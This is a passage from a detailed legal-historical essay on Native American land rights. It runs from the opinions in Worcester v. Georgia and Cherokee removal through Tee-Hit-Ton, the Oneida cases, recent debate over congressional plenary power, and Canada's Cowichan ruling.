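John McLean agreed with the result and was scathing about Georgia's timing. He wrote that it would be a "singular argument" to tolerate Cherokee government while it relied on "the rifle and the tomahawk" but suppress it once it had adopted courts and laws. He also cited Georgia's own past actions. The state had voided surveys of Native land in 1783 and asked its governor to remove intruders in 1814. In the 1796 act that repealed the Yazoo sale, it had described its western lands as subject to an Indian title that the state could buy.

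McLean, however, followed *Johnson* on property. He wrote that nobody had ever questioned the nations' right of occupancy, but that "the fee in the soil has been considered in the Government." He also thought their self-government was meant to be temporary. In his view, they could enjoy only "a very limited independence" inside a state, and sound policy required them eventually to exchange their land or merge with the population around them. If the federal government wished to withdraw its protection, he thought it should first repeal the laws and treaties that promised that protection, and judges had to enforce them until it did.

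McLean also wrote that Worcester could challenge Georgia's laws only "insofar as they affect his interests." Most of Georgia's program, including its annulment of Cherokee law and its ban on Cherokee testimony, did not affect a white missionary's sentence.

Henry Baldwin dissented, although he had signed the order bringing the case to the Court. The official reporter never received his opinion, but a Georgia newspaper printed it in April 1832. In *The Cherokee Case*, Baldwin first objected that only the clerk had certified the Georgia court's record, although the writ had ordered the judges to send it. He thought a court about to annul a state's criminal law should be strict about its own procedure. McLean answered by counting earlier cases from the state courts. In the nine years he listed, clerks alone had certified forty records and judges only fifteen. The forty included the record in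 *M'Culloch v. Maryland*, one of the Court's most important cases.

On the merits, Baldwin denied that any "third power" could exist inside Georgia besides the state and the United States. The Constitution forbids Congress to create a new state within an existing one, so he thought Congress could not achieve the same result through treaties with a tribe. He also read the Compact of 1802 as a mutual cession in which the United States gave Georgia whatever claim it had to soil and jurisdiction within the state's remaining borders. This second argument is weak, because Georgia would not have needed the federal promise to extinguish Indian title if it already held the land free of any other right.

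### Georgia's refusal and the missionaries' release

The Supreme Court dismissed the charges against Worcester and Butler and sent a mandate ordering the Gwinnett County court to carry out its judgment. The Georgia court did not comply, and Lumpkin kept both men in prison. By then the justices had ended their term and would not sit again until January 1833.

The Supreme Court justices had little power to enforce their decision. Under section 25 of the Judiciary Act, they generally had to send a case back to the state court, and could order the judgment carried out themselves only if they had already sent the case back once. A federal judge could not free the missionaries by habeas corpus, an order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, because the Act did not extend that power to people serving state sentences. In the spring of 1832, no court had yet issued an order that the president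 was bound to carry out.

In the best-known story about the case, Jackson says, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it," but he may never have said it. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley published the remark in 1864, long after Jackson's death, and named a former congressman as his source. No known record from 1832 contains it. Still, the remark fits Jackson's attitude fairly well. In April 1832 he wrote to his friend John Coffee that the decision was "still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield.

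Jackson did not need a court order to protect Cherokee land. The act of 1802 allowed the army to arrest trespassers, and McLean recalled that George Washington had been ready to use force to remove intruders. The Court's weak powers explain why two missionaries stayed in prison through 1832, but not why Jackson left the treaties unenforced.

In November 1832, South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Jackson was prepared to use force against South Carolina and did not want Georgia to join it, so his allies pressed Lumpkin to release the missionaries. Friends of the missionaries urged them to stop litigating. In December, Georgia repealed the law the missionaries had broken. In January 1833, Worcester and Butler told Lumpkin that they would not ask the Supreme Court for further action, and he freed them on January 14.

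The missionaries' release ended the one case in which the justices might soon have directly ordered enforcement of their judgment, and it left Georgia's other laws operating in Cherokee territory. In March 1833, to protect customs officers in South Carolina, Congress gave federal judges the power to free people whom a state had jailed for acts done under federal law. That power might have helped the missionaries a year earlier, so Congress could fill at least one gap in the Court's powers when it wanted to.

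### The lottery

Georgia began giving away Cherokee land by lottery in October 1832, while the missionaries were still in prison. It offered about 18,300 farm lots of 160 acres and about 35,000 lots of 40 acres in the gold district, more than four million acres in all. The winners were white Georgians, who paid the state small fees. Under *Worcester*, most of the land still belonged to the Cherokee, who had not agreed to sell it.

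The Court's earlier decisions had lent legal support to this kind of grant. Under *Fletcher v. Peck* and *Johnson*, a lottery winner could claim that he already owned his lot, subject to the Cherokee right of occupancy. *Worcester*'s interpretation of the charters gave him at most a claim to the land if the Cherokee ever sold it.

Neither view allowed a lottery winner to move in. Even under *Johnson*, occupancy could defeat an action of ejectment, and the act of 1802 made merely surveying Native land a federal crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. Georgia at first told winners to leave Cherokee families on the lots the families had improved, but it gradually weakened this protection, and many winners did not wait. When John Ross, the principal chief, came home from Washington in the spring of 1835, he found a lottery winner's family in his house. Under the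 doctrine, the winners had something that looked like title, but they could take possession only because federal officials did not enforce the law against them.

### The Treaty of New Echota

Georgia had also prepared for a sale by Cherokee who had no authority to act for their government. Its act of 1829 set a penalty of four to six years' hard labor for trying to deter a Cherokee from ceding land. Its act of 1830 made it a crime for the Cherokee council to meet, except with state or federal commissioners. Cherokee leaders could no longer legally gather in their own capital to govern, though they could still meet there to sell their land. The council moved its meetings to Red Clay, in Tennessee.

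The failure to enforce *Worcester* divided the Cherokee. John Ridge, a leading opponent of removal, went to see Jackson after the decision and learned that he would not use federal power against Georgia. Ridge, his father Major Ridge and the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot came to believe that the Cherokee Nation would be destroyed if it stayed and should get the best terms it could for leaving. Their opponents called them traitors, but they were right that the federal government would not protect the Cherokee.

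In October 1835 the council at Red Clay rejected a treaty offering $5 million for all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi. The federal commissioner, John Schermerhorn, then called a meeting for December at New Echota and announced that he would count anyone who stayed away as consenting. In November the Georgia guard crossed into Tennessee, arrested Ross, and held him for nearly two weeks. At most a few hundred of the more than 16,000 Cherokee came to New Echota.

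Twenty Cherokee, including Major Ridge and Boudinot, signed the Treaty of New Echota on December 29, 1835. John Ridge signed later in Washington. No officer of the Cherokee government signed on its behalf. The United States agreed to pay $5 million and gave the nation two years to leave. The payment was roughly seventy cents an acre, far more than most Native nations had received but well below the federal minimum resale price of $1.25. One article would have let some Cherokee stay in the East on 160-acre farms. Jackson objected, and the parties removed it in March 1836 in return for another $600,000, partly to cover the cost of removal.

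Ross took petitions with more than 15,000 names to Washington, which must have included those of many children. The Senate ratified the treaty on May 18, 1836, by 31 votes to 15. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present, so a single changed vote would have defeated it.

Federal officials could have seized the land without a treaty, but they went to considerable trouble to get one because American law treated a cession to the United States as the proper way to end a right of occupancy. In that sense the doctrine worked as Marshall had described it. But he had written that the nations kept their land until they consented to give it up, without explaining who could consent for a nation whose government refused. Georgia had made that government's meetings illegal, and the president and the Senate were free to recognize the signers they preferred. Because the United States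 was the only lawful buyer, the Cherokee could not sell to someone who would deal with Ross instead.

The treaty also fixed the lottery titles by removing the Cherokee right of occupancy from the winners' grants, so Georgia did not have to reissue them. Settlers who had broken federal law by moving in early ended up with ordinary Georgia titles.

### Valuing the farms

Under the treaty, the United States had to pay individual Cherokee for their improvements, meaning the buildings, fences, cleared fields and orchards that made the land more valuable. From 1836 federal agents went from farm to farm to appraise them. The agents described houses and cabins, estimated the acres under cultivation, counted apple and peach trees, and valued ferries by their income. A wealthy planter with a brick house might be owed many thousands of dollars, while a family with a cabin and a few acres of corn might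 be owed very little.

The appraisers followed Cherokee law, which treated improvements as private property and land as common, so no family was paid individually for the soil under its orchard. The payments were less generous than the careful inventories suggest, because the money came out of the $5 million that the United States was paying the Cherokee Nation for its land. Officials also deducted a family's debts before paying it.

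The agents were supposed to value improvements that Cherokee had already lost, including those that Georgia's laws had taken. As a result, the Cherokee paid from their own treaty fund for losses that Georgia and its lottery winners had caused. The United States respected Cherokee private property enough to measure and price it, but did not let the owners decide whether to sell.

### Removal and its death toll

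By the deadline of May 23, 1838, only about 2,000 Cherokee had left. Most of the others did not accept the treaty as theirs. General Winfield Scott, commanding about 7,000 regular soldiers and militia, began rounding them up in Georgia three days later. Soldiers took families from their homes, often with only what they could carry, and held them in crowded camps. In some places looters arrived before the families were out of sight.

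The army sent the first groups west in June. Heat, drought and disease killed so many that Scott agreed to postpone the remaining departures until autumn, and Ross's government took over the arrangements. About 13,000 people then traveled in detachments under Cherokee leaders, most of them overland for some 800 miles or more. The last arrived in March 1839. The travelers included many of the roughly 1,600 Black people whom Cherokee owners held in slavery.

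Nobody made a complete count of the dead. The most widely repeated figure, about 4,000, comes from Elizur Butler, the physician who had gone to prison with Worcester and later traveled west with one of the detachments. He guessed that about 2,000 people had died in the camps and another 2,000 on the journey. He had seen much of both but had no access to full records.

Subtracting the number of people who reached the West from the 1835 census total also gives about 4,000 deaths. This method counts anyone who escaped or stayed behind as dead, including more than a thousand Cherokee in North Carolina, so some later estimates are as low as 2,000. The detachment leaders' surviving reports record only a few hundred deaths, but they are incomplete and leave out deaths in the camps.

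The demographer Russell Thornton reached a much higher estimate in 1984. He projected how large the Cherokee population would have been without removal and compared this with later counts. The difference for 1835 to 1840 was more than 10,000 people. It includes children who were never born as well as people who died, and Thornton thought about 8,000 deaths was a reasonable possibility. His result depends heavily on the growth rate he assumed. Unlike Butler's figure, it covers deaths soon after arrival.

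## What did later American courts make of the right of occupancy?

After Marshall died in 1835, courts drew on two versions of the right of occupancy from his opinions. The government could end the right by purchase or conquest under *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, but only with the Native nation's consent under *Worcester v. Georgia*. Courts usually defended a nation's occupancy against individuals, railroads and local governments, but rarely against Congress. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the United States may take land held under Indian title without paying for it.

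### Occupancy against other claimants

The Court's most famous praise of Native title came in *Mitchel v. United States* (1835), a ruling in favor of white land buyers. Colin Mitchel and his partners claimed about 1.2 million acres in Florida, which Creek and Seminole leaders had ceded to a trading firm in 1804 and 1806 to pay off debts. Florida's Spanish governors had approved the cessions. The Court ruled for Mitchel because the United States had promised to respect such titles when it acquired Florida by the treaty of 1819.

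Justice Henry Baldwin, who had voted against the Cherokee in 1831 and 1832, wrote the opinion. Nearly repeating his words of 1831, he called it a settled principle that the right of occupancy was "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites." He also wrote that the nations' hunting grounds "were as much in their actual possession as the cleared fields" of white settlers. The result is consistent with *Johnson*, because the Florida traders had the Crown's permission to buy and the Illinois and Wabash companies did not. Mitchel's title began with the nations' cessions, so Baldwin needed them to have held something of value to sell.

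In *Johnson*, Marshall had described occupancy as a defense against an action of ejectment. The Court went further in *Marsh v. Brooks* (1850), a dispute over land in Iowa that a treaty had set aside for people of mixed Sac and Fox descent. The Court wrote that the holder of an Indian right of occupancy could also sue for ejectment, and that this was "not open to question." It gave little argument for the point, but later judges relied on it when Native nations began to sue for their land.

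*United States v. Santa Fe Pacific Railroad* (1941) gave the right of occupancy its fullest protection. In 1866, Congress had granted land in Arizona to the railroad's predecessor while the Hualapai were living on part of it. The United States sued the railroad on their behalf. The Hualapai had no treaty confirming their land, and the railroad argued that they had no title without some formal recognition.

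Justice William O. Douglas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Indian title needs no treaty or statute. A nation must prove as a matter of fact that it exclusively occupied a definable territory from time immemorial. Congress can end that title, but a court should find that it has done so only if its intention is plain. In 1874 the army had forced the Hualapai onto a reservation beside the Colorado River, but they soon returned home. Douglas held that this removal had not extinguished their title.

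The Hualapai still lost much of the land. They had asked for a reservation in their own country and accepted one in 1883, and Douglas treated this as giving up their claim to the land outside it. He also wrote that Congress could extinguish Indian title by purchase, by the sword or by other means. Under *Santa Fe*, courts can require Congress to make its intent to extinguish title clear, but they cannot review whether it acted justly.

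### Plenary power

By then the Court had given Congress what lawyers call plenary power, a very broad authority over Native nations. That began with an 1883 case in which the Court held that federal courts could not try a Lakota man named Crow Dog for killing another Lakota on their reservation. Congress responded with the Major Crimes Act of 1885, which made murder and several other crimes federal offenses when one Native person committed them against another on a reservation. Federal prosecutors used the act against Kagama, who had killed another Native man on the Hoopa Valley reservation in California.

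The Court upheld the act in *United States v. Kagama* (1886), but had trouble finding a clause of the Constitution that authorized it. The government relied on Congress's power to regulate commerce with the tribes. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in *Quentin Veneno, Jr. v. United States* (2025) that the Court called this "a very strained construction," because the act punished crimes that had nothing to do with trade. The Court referred instead to federal power over territories and to the discovery doctrine. It reasoned that the tribes were "wards of the nation," and that their weakness gave the federal government a duty to protect them and with it the power to do so.

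Marshall had compared the Cherokee to a ward partly to explain why they were not a foreign state. In *Kagama*, the Court used the comparison to justify Congress's power to govern tribes. The comparison does not justify that much power. A guardian may need authority to protect a ward from other people, but it does not follow that the guardian may replace the ward's own courts.

*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) extended Congress's plenary power to tribal land. In the Treaty of Medicine Lodge (1867), the United States had promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no later cession of their reservation would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners produced an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest, more than two million acres. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf and others said that the commissioners had misled the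 signers and collected too few signatures. Congress changed the terms and ratified the agreement anyway in 1900, and the government distributed the land to settlers by lottery the next year.

The Court ruled against Lone Wolf without deciding whether the signatures were sufficient. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had always had plenary authority over tribal relations and could override the treaty. He described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property, and said that courts must presume Congress had acted in perfect good faith.

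Part of this reasoning was ordinary law, since Congress can override a treaty with any country by passing a later statute, and American courts will follow the statute. But ending a treaty's protection does not transfer property, so repealing a treaty with France would not give the United States the American land that French citizens own. White avoided this difficulty by treating the sale as the management of a ward's assets. The Kiowa and Comanche had a written version of the consent rule that Marshall endorsed in *Worcester*, but it did not protect them.

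### The timber in *Tee-Hit-Ton*

After *Lone Wolf*, Congress clearly could end Native occupancy, but whether it had to pay was less clear. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so the answer depended on whether occupancy counted as property.

The Tee-Hit-Ton, a clan of the Tlingit people of southeastern Alaska, had about 65 members in the early 1950s. They claimed more than 350,000 acres in and near the Tongass National Forest. In August 1947, Congress authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to sell timber in the forest "notwithstanding any claim of possessory rights," and ordered the Treasury to keep the receipts in a special account until title was settled. On August 20, 1951, the Secretary contracted to sell all the merchantable timber in the clan's area to a private company.

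The clan sued for compensation in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the United States. No statute required payment for this timber, so the clan had to base its claim on the Constitution. It argued that it owned the land outright, or else that Congress had recognized its right to possess it permanently. The Court of Claims found that the clan had held Indian title before the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, but dismissed the case because Congress had never recognized that title.

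The Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to three on February 7, 1955, according to Ballotpedia's *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States (1955)*. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for the majority, described Indian title as "permission from the whites to occupy." In his account, the tribes had been sovereign over their territory until the whites conquered it and then let them stay on part of it. He wrote that this occupancy "is not a property right" and that the government protects it against intruders but may end it "without any legally enforceable obligation to compensate the Indians."

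Reed called this "the rule derived from *Johnson v. McIntosh*." Yet *Johnson* was a dispute between two private parties, and Marshall did not discuss whether the government had to pay for occupancy. Reed quoted Marshall at length on conquest and on the retreat of the game, but left out his statement that the inhabitants had "a legal as well as just claim to retain possession." Reed also treated occupancy as something the sovereign "grants," although in *Johnson* the inhabitants' claim was older than any European government's.

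He had better support for his statement that no Supreme Court decision had ever required compensation for taking unrecognized Indian title. The clan's best precedent was a 1946 ruling, from which Reed had dissented, that the Tillamook and other peoples of coastal Oregon could recover payment for land they had lost without a ratified treaty. A federal appeals court soon read the ruling to mean that the Constitution protected Tlingit land in Alaska. But Congress had passed a special act allowing the Oregon claims, and in 1951 the Supreme Court explained that the recovery did not rest on the Fifth Amendment, so the Tillamook received no interest.

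Interest greatly increased what the government might owe. The Oregon land was worth about $3 million when the government took it, and the Court of Claims had added $14 million in interest. Reed noted in a footnote the government's warning that similar pending claims came to $9 billion with interest. He later wrote that the country's growth required "congressional contributions for Indian lands" instead of a constitutional duty to pay. This argument about cost would apply equally well to any other group with a large, old claim.

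#### Hunters, chiefs and schoolboys

The Tee-Hit-Ton also argued that the conquest theory did not fit Alaska, because Russia had never taken their land the way other Europeans took the rest of the continent. Reed answered that Russia had left the Tlingit most of their hunting and fishing territory but had taken whatever it wanted. But his own opinion also includes testimony from the clan's witness that a Tlingit chief gave Russians permission to build a house on the shore when they came to Wrangell harbor, which suggests a different relationship.

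That witness was the clan's chief, who had learned the boundaries by hunting and fishing with his uncle. He testified that the clan lived in sheltered villages in winter and along fishing streams and bays in summer. Any member could use any part of the land, and nobody else could trespass on it while he was using it. Reed concluded from this testimony and from published studies that the clan was in "a hunting and fishing stage of civilization," and that its claim was more one of sovereignty than of ownership.

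The distinction mattered under the conquest theory because a conqueror replaces the old sovereign but, as Marshall acknowledged in *Johnson*, should ordinarily leave private property alone. Reed classified the clan's claim as sovereignty, which conquest destroys. But a group can share land among its members and still own it against outsiders. The Cherokee constitution had also made land common property, and Marshall did not think this weakened the Cherokee claim.

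Reed had to distinguish *Cariño v. Insular Government* (1909), in which the Court upheld the title of an Igorot farmer in the Philippines who had no document from Spain or the United States. The farmer claimed about 370 acres that his family had fenced and used for three generations, while the clan claimed a vast and mostly uncultivated territory. Reed also reasoned that Congress had undertaken to administer the Philippines for the benefit of its people, whereas in North America "the dominant purpose of the whites" had been "to occupy the land." In effect, he treated the government's wish to have the land as a reason to give the people living on it a weaker right to it.

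Near the end of his opinion, Reed wrote that "every American schoolboy knows" that the tribes lost their land by force, and that even when they ceded millions of acres by treaty, "it was not a sale, but the conquerors' will that deprived them." This often describes the parties' bargaining power accurately, as the Treaty of New Echota shows. But it is an odd statement of law, because the United States had insisted on the form of a sale for more than a century and a half, and settlers' titles in much of the country depended on those sales being valid.

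#### What the dissenters disputed

Douglas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justice Felix Frankfurter. He thought Congress had recognized the Tlingit's rights in the Alaska Organic Act of 1884, which protected Native people's possession of any land they then used, occupied or claimed. He did not argue that the Constitution protects unrecognized Indian title.

The same section left "the terms under which such persons may acquire title" to future legislation. The majority took this to mean that Congress had postponed the whole question. Douglas thought "title" here meant formal documents of ownership. The section also let miners perfect their titles at once, and he read it as making Native people wait only for those documents.

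Douglas supported this with the Senate debate. The original draft protected only land that Native people were actually occupying. Senator Preston Plumb of Kansas joked that white men would interpret this to mean "about 2 feet by 6 to each Indian," and the Senate accepted his amendment to add land that Native people claimed. Senator Benjamin Harrison, the future president, said that the committee meant to save Native people's rights "from all possible invasion." Douglas would have sent the case back for findings on whether those rights included the timber.

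Douglas's reading of the 1884 act is at least as plausible as the majority's, since a promise not to disturb people in land they claim is hard to reconcile with selling all the trees on it. But his argument depended on the act, and none of the eight justices wrote that immemorial possession alone entitled the clan to payment.

### Recognized title and the Indian Claims Commission

If Congress has confirmed a nation's land by treaty or statute, the nation holds what lawyers call recognized title, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes it. Reed accepted this in *Tee-Hit-Ton*. Recognition can take any form, but Congress must definitely intend to give the nation legal rights, "not merely permissive occupation."

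*United States v. Shoshone Tribe* (1938) illustrates the difference. The Eastern Shoshone held a reservation in Wyoming under a treaty of 1868, and the government later settled the Northern Arapaho on it. The Court held that the Shoshone were entitled to the value of the timber and minerals as well as the use of the surface. The Tee-Hit-Ton received nothing for their timber because Congress had made no similar promise to them.

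The table compares the two kinds of Native title with a settler's fee simple, as the law stood after *Tee-Hit-Ton*.

| | Unrecognized Indian title | Recognized title | Settler's fee simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Long and exclusive occupation | Treaty or statute | Usually a government patent |
| Can the holder sue a trespasser? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the holder sell without federal consent? | No | No | Yes |
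| Must Congress pay for taking it? | Only if a statute provides for payment | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Constitution require interest from the date of taking? | No | Yes | Yes |

The oldest right in the table has the weakest protection.

Recognized title was hard to reconcile with *Lone Wolf*, since the Kiowa and Comanche had held their reservation by treaty. The Court partly resolved the conflict in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). Congress had taken the Black Hills in 1877 with the signatures of only about a tenth of the adult Sioux men, although the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) required three quarters. The Court declined to presume that Congress had acted in good faith. It held that Congress acts as a trustee only when it makes a good-faith effort to give a nation the full value of its land. When it does not, it must pay as it would for any other taking. The award was $17.1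 million for the land, or more than $100 million with interest since 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

For nations without recognized title, payment depended on Congress. Since 1863 it had barred the Court of Claims from hearing claims based on Native treaties, so each nation needed a special act before it could sue. In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission to settle all the old claims. Nations had five years to file claims that had arisen before August 13, 1946. They could seek payment for unrecognized title, and even for dealings that were lawful but less than "fair and honorable." The Commission could not hear the Tee-Hit-Ton's claim because it arose from a timber sale made in 1951.

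The Commission could award money but could not return land. It normally based awards on the land's value on the date of the taking, with no interest for unrecognized title, and could deduct some of what the government had spent on the nation since then. By the time it closed in 1978, it had awarded about $800 million. Reed described such payments as "a matter of grace, not because of legal liability."

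An award also ended any remaining claim to the land. The Commission awarded the Western Shoshone about $26 million, a little over a dollar an acre, for some 24 million acres, mostly in Nevada, valued as of 1872. Many Western Shoshone said they had never lost the land and did not want the money. Two sisters, Mary and Carrie Dann, kept grazing cattle there without federal permits. In *United States v. Dann* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the government had paid the Western Shoshone when it put the award into a Treasury account that it held in trust for them, and that this settled their claim even though they had accepted none of the money.

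The Tlingit and other Alaska Natives did better in Congress than they had in court. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (1971) extinguished aboriginal title throughout the state in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Plans to build an oil pipeline across Alaska had made the claims more urgent to settle.

### The Oneida cases and *Sherrill*

*Tee-Hit-Ton* concerned takings by the United States, whereas the Oneida Indian Nation of New York had lost most of its land to a state. In 1795, New York bought about 100,000 acres from the Oneida without a federal treaty, although the Secretary of War had warned its governor that the trade act of 1793 required one. Two counties later owned part of the land, and in 1970 the Oneida sued them for two years' rent.

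In *Oneida Indian Nation v. County of Oneida* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a Native nation's right to possess its land comes from federal law, so federal courts could hear the case. Lower courts had dismissed it as an ordinary state-law dispute about possession. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled for the Oneida on the merits by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell found that no time limit barred the suit and that the Oneida could recover damages for an unlawful sale in 1795.

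The ban on unauthorized purchases, which had deprived Native nations of competing buyers, now gave the Oneida grounds to challenge New York's purchase 175 years after it happened. But the damages for the 872 acres came to $16,694 plus interest. Powell left open whether fairness to the present landowners might limit what else the Oneida could recover, such as the land itself. The dissenters would have dismissed the case because the Oneida had waited too long.

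The Oneida also bought back some of the land on the open market, including parcels in the city of Sherrill, New York, in 1997 and 1998. They refused to pay property tax on these parcels. They reasoned that they had never lawfully lost their ancient right to the land and now held the fee as well, so it was tribal territory again.

In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the nation could not rekindle "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold." Non-Native people had owned and governed the area for two centuries, and a patchwork of tax-free parcels would disrupt local government. In her first footnote, she cited the discovery doctrine as the source of the government's title to Native land. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that only Congress could end the nation's immunity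 from local taxes.

Ginsburg said she was leaving the 1985 damages ruling undisturbed, but within months the federal appeals court for New York threw out a judgment of almost $248 million for the Cayuga, whose land the state had also bought unlawfully. The court reasoned that claims to recover land after so long are inherently disruptive, even if the nation would accept money instead. In 2010 it dismissed the Oneida's larger claim on similar grounds. The Supreme Court declined to review either decision.

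The delay had several causes, including the nations' poverty, the lack of a court willing to hear them before 1974, and the United States' failure to enforce its own law. Judges normally hold delay against people who could have acted sooner and chose not to, so these rulings are rather harsh. They are also an exception, because courts usually uphold the right of occupancy against everyone but Congress.

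### The law in 2026

American courts still enforce Indian title when a nation can prove it and nobody has plainly extinguished it. The leading recent example concerns the Valles Caldera, a volcanic basin of about 89,000 acres in New Mexico. Congress let a family take the land as part of a settlement in 1860, and the United States bought it in 2000. The Pueblo of Jemez sued in 2012, claiming it had held Indian title all along.

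A trial judge ruled that the grant of 1860 had ended any such title. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Denver reversed that ruling because, under *Santa Fe*, a private owner takes the fee subject to the right of occupancy. Jemez then lost at trial because other nations had also used the basin, and Indian title requires exclusive use. In 2023 the appeals court upheld most of that decision but held that Jemez has aboriginal title to one part of the basin, Banco Bonito. A tribe can still win in court on the right that Marshall described in 1823, although under *Tee-Hit-Ton* Congress could extinguish that right without paying for it.

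Plenary power has come under more pressure than the compensation rule. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court upheld the Indian Child Welfare Act, which favors placing Native children with relatives or other Native families. The majority again called Congress's power over Native affairs plenary, but added that it must come "from the Constitution, not the atmosphere."

Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately to argue against plenary power. He thought Congress's constitutional power to manage the country's relations with Native nations and keep the states from interfering was enough to uphold the child welfare law, but did not allow Congress to "reassign to the federal government inherent sovereign authorities that belong to the Tribes."

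Gorsuch returned to the subject on November 10, 2025, when the Court refused to hear a challenge to *Kagama* by Quentin Veneno, whom federal prosecutors had charged under the Major Crimes Act. In dissent, he called plenary power a theory that "should make this Court blush." He thought its only real basis was a belief in Native inferiority. He conceded that it had stood for many years but compared it to *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation. He argued that if the Court overruled *Kagama*, tribal courts could try serious crimes themselves, and federal help could continue by treaty.

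Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined him, and the Court needs four votes to take a case. The two justices also disagree. Turtle Talk's *Veneno v. United States*, a post on a Native law blog, notes that Thomas finds little constitutional support for any federal power over Native affairs, while Gorsuch finds a good deal. Thomas has attacked tribal sovereignty as well as congressional power, so ending plenary power would not necessarily strengthen Native nations.

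Under current law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule*, Congress could dissolve a tribe on its own authority, for any reason or none. Schulzke (2025), in *The Court's Blush*, observes that some would say the Court created this power in *Kagama* rather than recognized it. But overruling *Kagama* would not by itself change the law of compensation. Gorsuch wrote about crime and self-government and did not mention *Tee-Hit-Ton*. A later Court could hold that Congress has no general power to govern the nations and still hold that it owes them nothing for unrecognized title.

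### A Canadian court takes another view

Canadian law also began from the Proclamation of 1763 and the idea of a Crown title burdened by Native occupancy, but Canada has protected Aboriginal rights in its constitution since 1982. On August 7, 2025, in *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, British Columbia trial judge Barbara Young declared that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to about 732 acres in the city of Richmond. Their ancestors had a fishing village there in 1846 and used it for a few months each summer. This seasonal use did not defeat their claim, although seasonal fishing had counted against the Tee-Hit-Ton.

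Young ruled that the province's grants of the land had not extinguished the Cowichan title, because the province had no constitutional power to do so. As Global News reported, she declared the titles held by the federal government and the city "defective and invalid." She suspended that declaration for eighteen months. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private owners' titles, and she did not, but she held that Aboriginal title is the senior right and that both kinds of title can exist on the same land. The law firm Blakes' bulletin *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner's Application to Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal Title* explains that the province must now negotiate with the Cowichan to reconcile the two.

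Marshall had also allowed a fee and a right of occupancy to exist in the same land, but he let the holder of the fee wait for the government to remove the occupants. Young instead requires the government to reach an agreement with the holders of the older right.

The ruling may be overturned. All the parties said they would appeal, including the Cowichan, who had claimed more than twice as much land. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, lists appeals against four of six findings and promises to defend private titles. In late June 2026, Young refused to reopen the trial for the area's largest private landowner. Blakes reports that she thought the landowner had known of the claim since at least 2016 and had waited to see the result. The landowner has appealed that decision too.

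New Brunswick's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in late 2025, when it refused to allow a declaration of Aboriginal title over privately owned land. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case. In the opinion piece *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, John Carpay criticizes the Cowichan decision and favors the New Brunswick approach, under which the government would compensate the Native claimants and private owners would keep their titles. He writes that the main arguments in the Cowichan appeal will be heard in November 2027.

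## Was the right of occupancy ownership, a lesser property right or a permission?

The Supreme Court said in *Mitchel* that the right of occupancy was as sacred as a fee simple, but in *Tee-Hit-Ton* it called the right a permission. The justices claimed to be applying settled law both times, and scholars still disagree about which description fits Marshall's opinions.

Watson (2011) describes four possible views of a Native nation's rights to its land in *The Doctrine of Discovery and the Elusive Definition of Indian Title*. The nation might own its land and be free to sell it to anyone. It might own the land but be able to sell only to the government. It might merely possess land that the government owns, until the government ends its possession. Or it might have no rights in the land at all, in which case any payment would only hurry its departure. The Supreme Court has rejected complete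 freedom to sell, and it has never held that the nations had no rights. Watson calls the two remaining positions "limited owner" and "limited possessor," and finds the first in *Worcester* and the second in *Johnson*.

### The case for ownership

Blumm (2004) argues in *Retracing the Discovery Doctrine* that the Native nations held a fee simple subject to the government's right of preemption. They kept the rights to possess, use and develop their land, and lost only the freedom to choose a buyer. The government had no right to enter or farm the land, either immediately or from a fixed future date. It had at most a chance of acquiring the land later, and Blumm thinks Marshall was wrong to describe this interest as seisin in fee.

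On this account the mistake began in *Fletcher v. Peck*. Marshall and Justice William Johnson apparently assumed that only one party could hold a fee in the same land, so if the nations held it, Georgia had no land to sell. But English law had long allowed one person's fee simple to end, and another's to begin, when a stated event occurred. A father could leave a farm to his daughter but provide that it would pass to her cousin if she ever moved away. The daughter owns the farm, and the cousin has an executory interest, a future right that takes effect by ending the daughter's ownership. Blumm compares the government's interest to the cousin's. On that view, Marshall could have recognized that Georgia had something to sell without calling the state the owner.

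The comparison has some faults. A grantor normally creates such an interest, and Blumm acknowledges that nobody had granted the nations their land. Watson adds that the rule against perpetuities generally voids an executory interest that might take effect more than twenty-one years after the death of someone alive when the interest began. A nation might not sell for centuries, so the government would need an exemption from the rule. The cousin also takes the farm without paying, whereas the government had to buy the land. Blumm's preferred label, a fee simple subject to preemption, avoids most of these difficulties.

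The historical evidence for ownership comes largely from the purchases that Felix Cohen described in *Original Indian Title* (1947). According to Blumm, Cohen compared the $15 million Napoleon received for Louisiana with the payments to Native nations, which were more than twenty times as large. In this view, the United States bought the power to govern the territory from France and the land itself from the Native nations.

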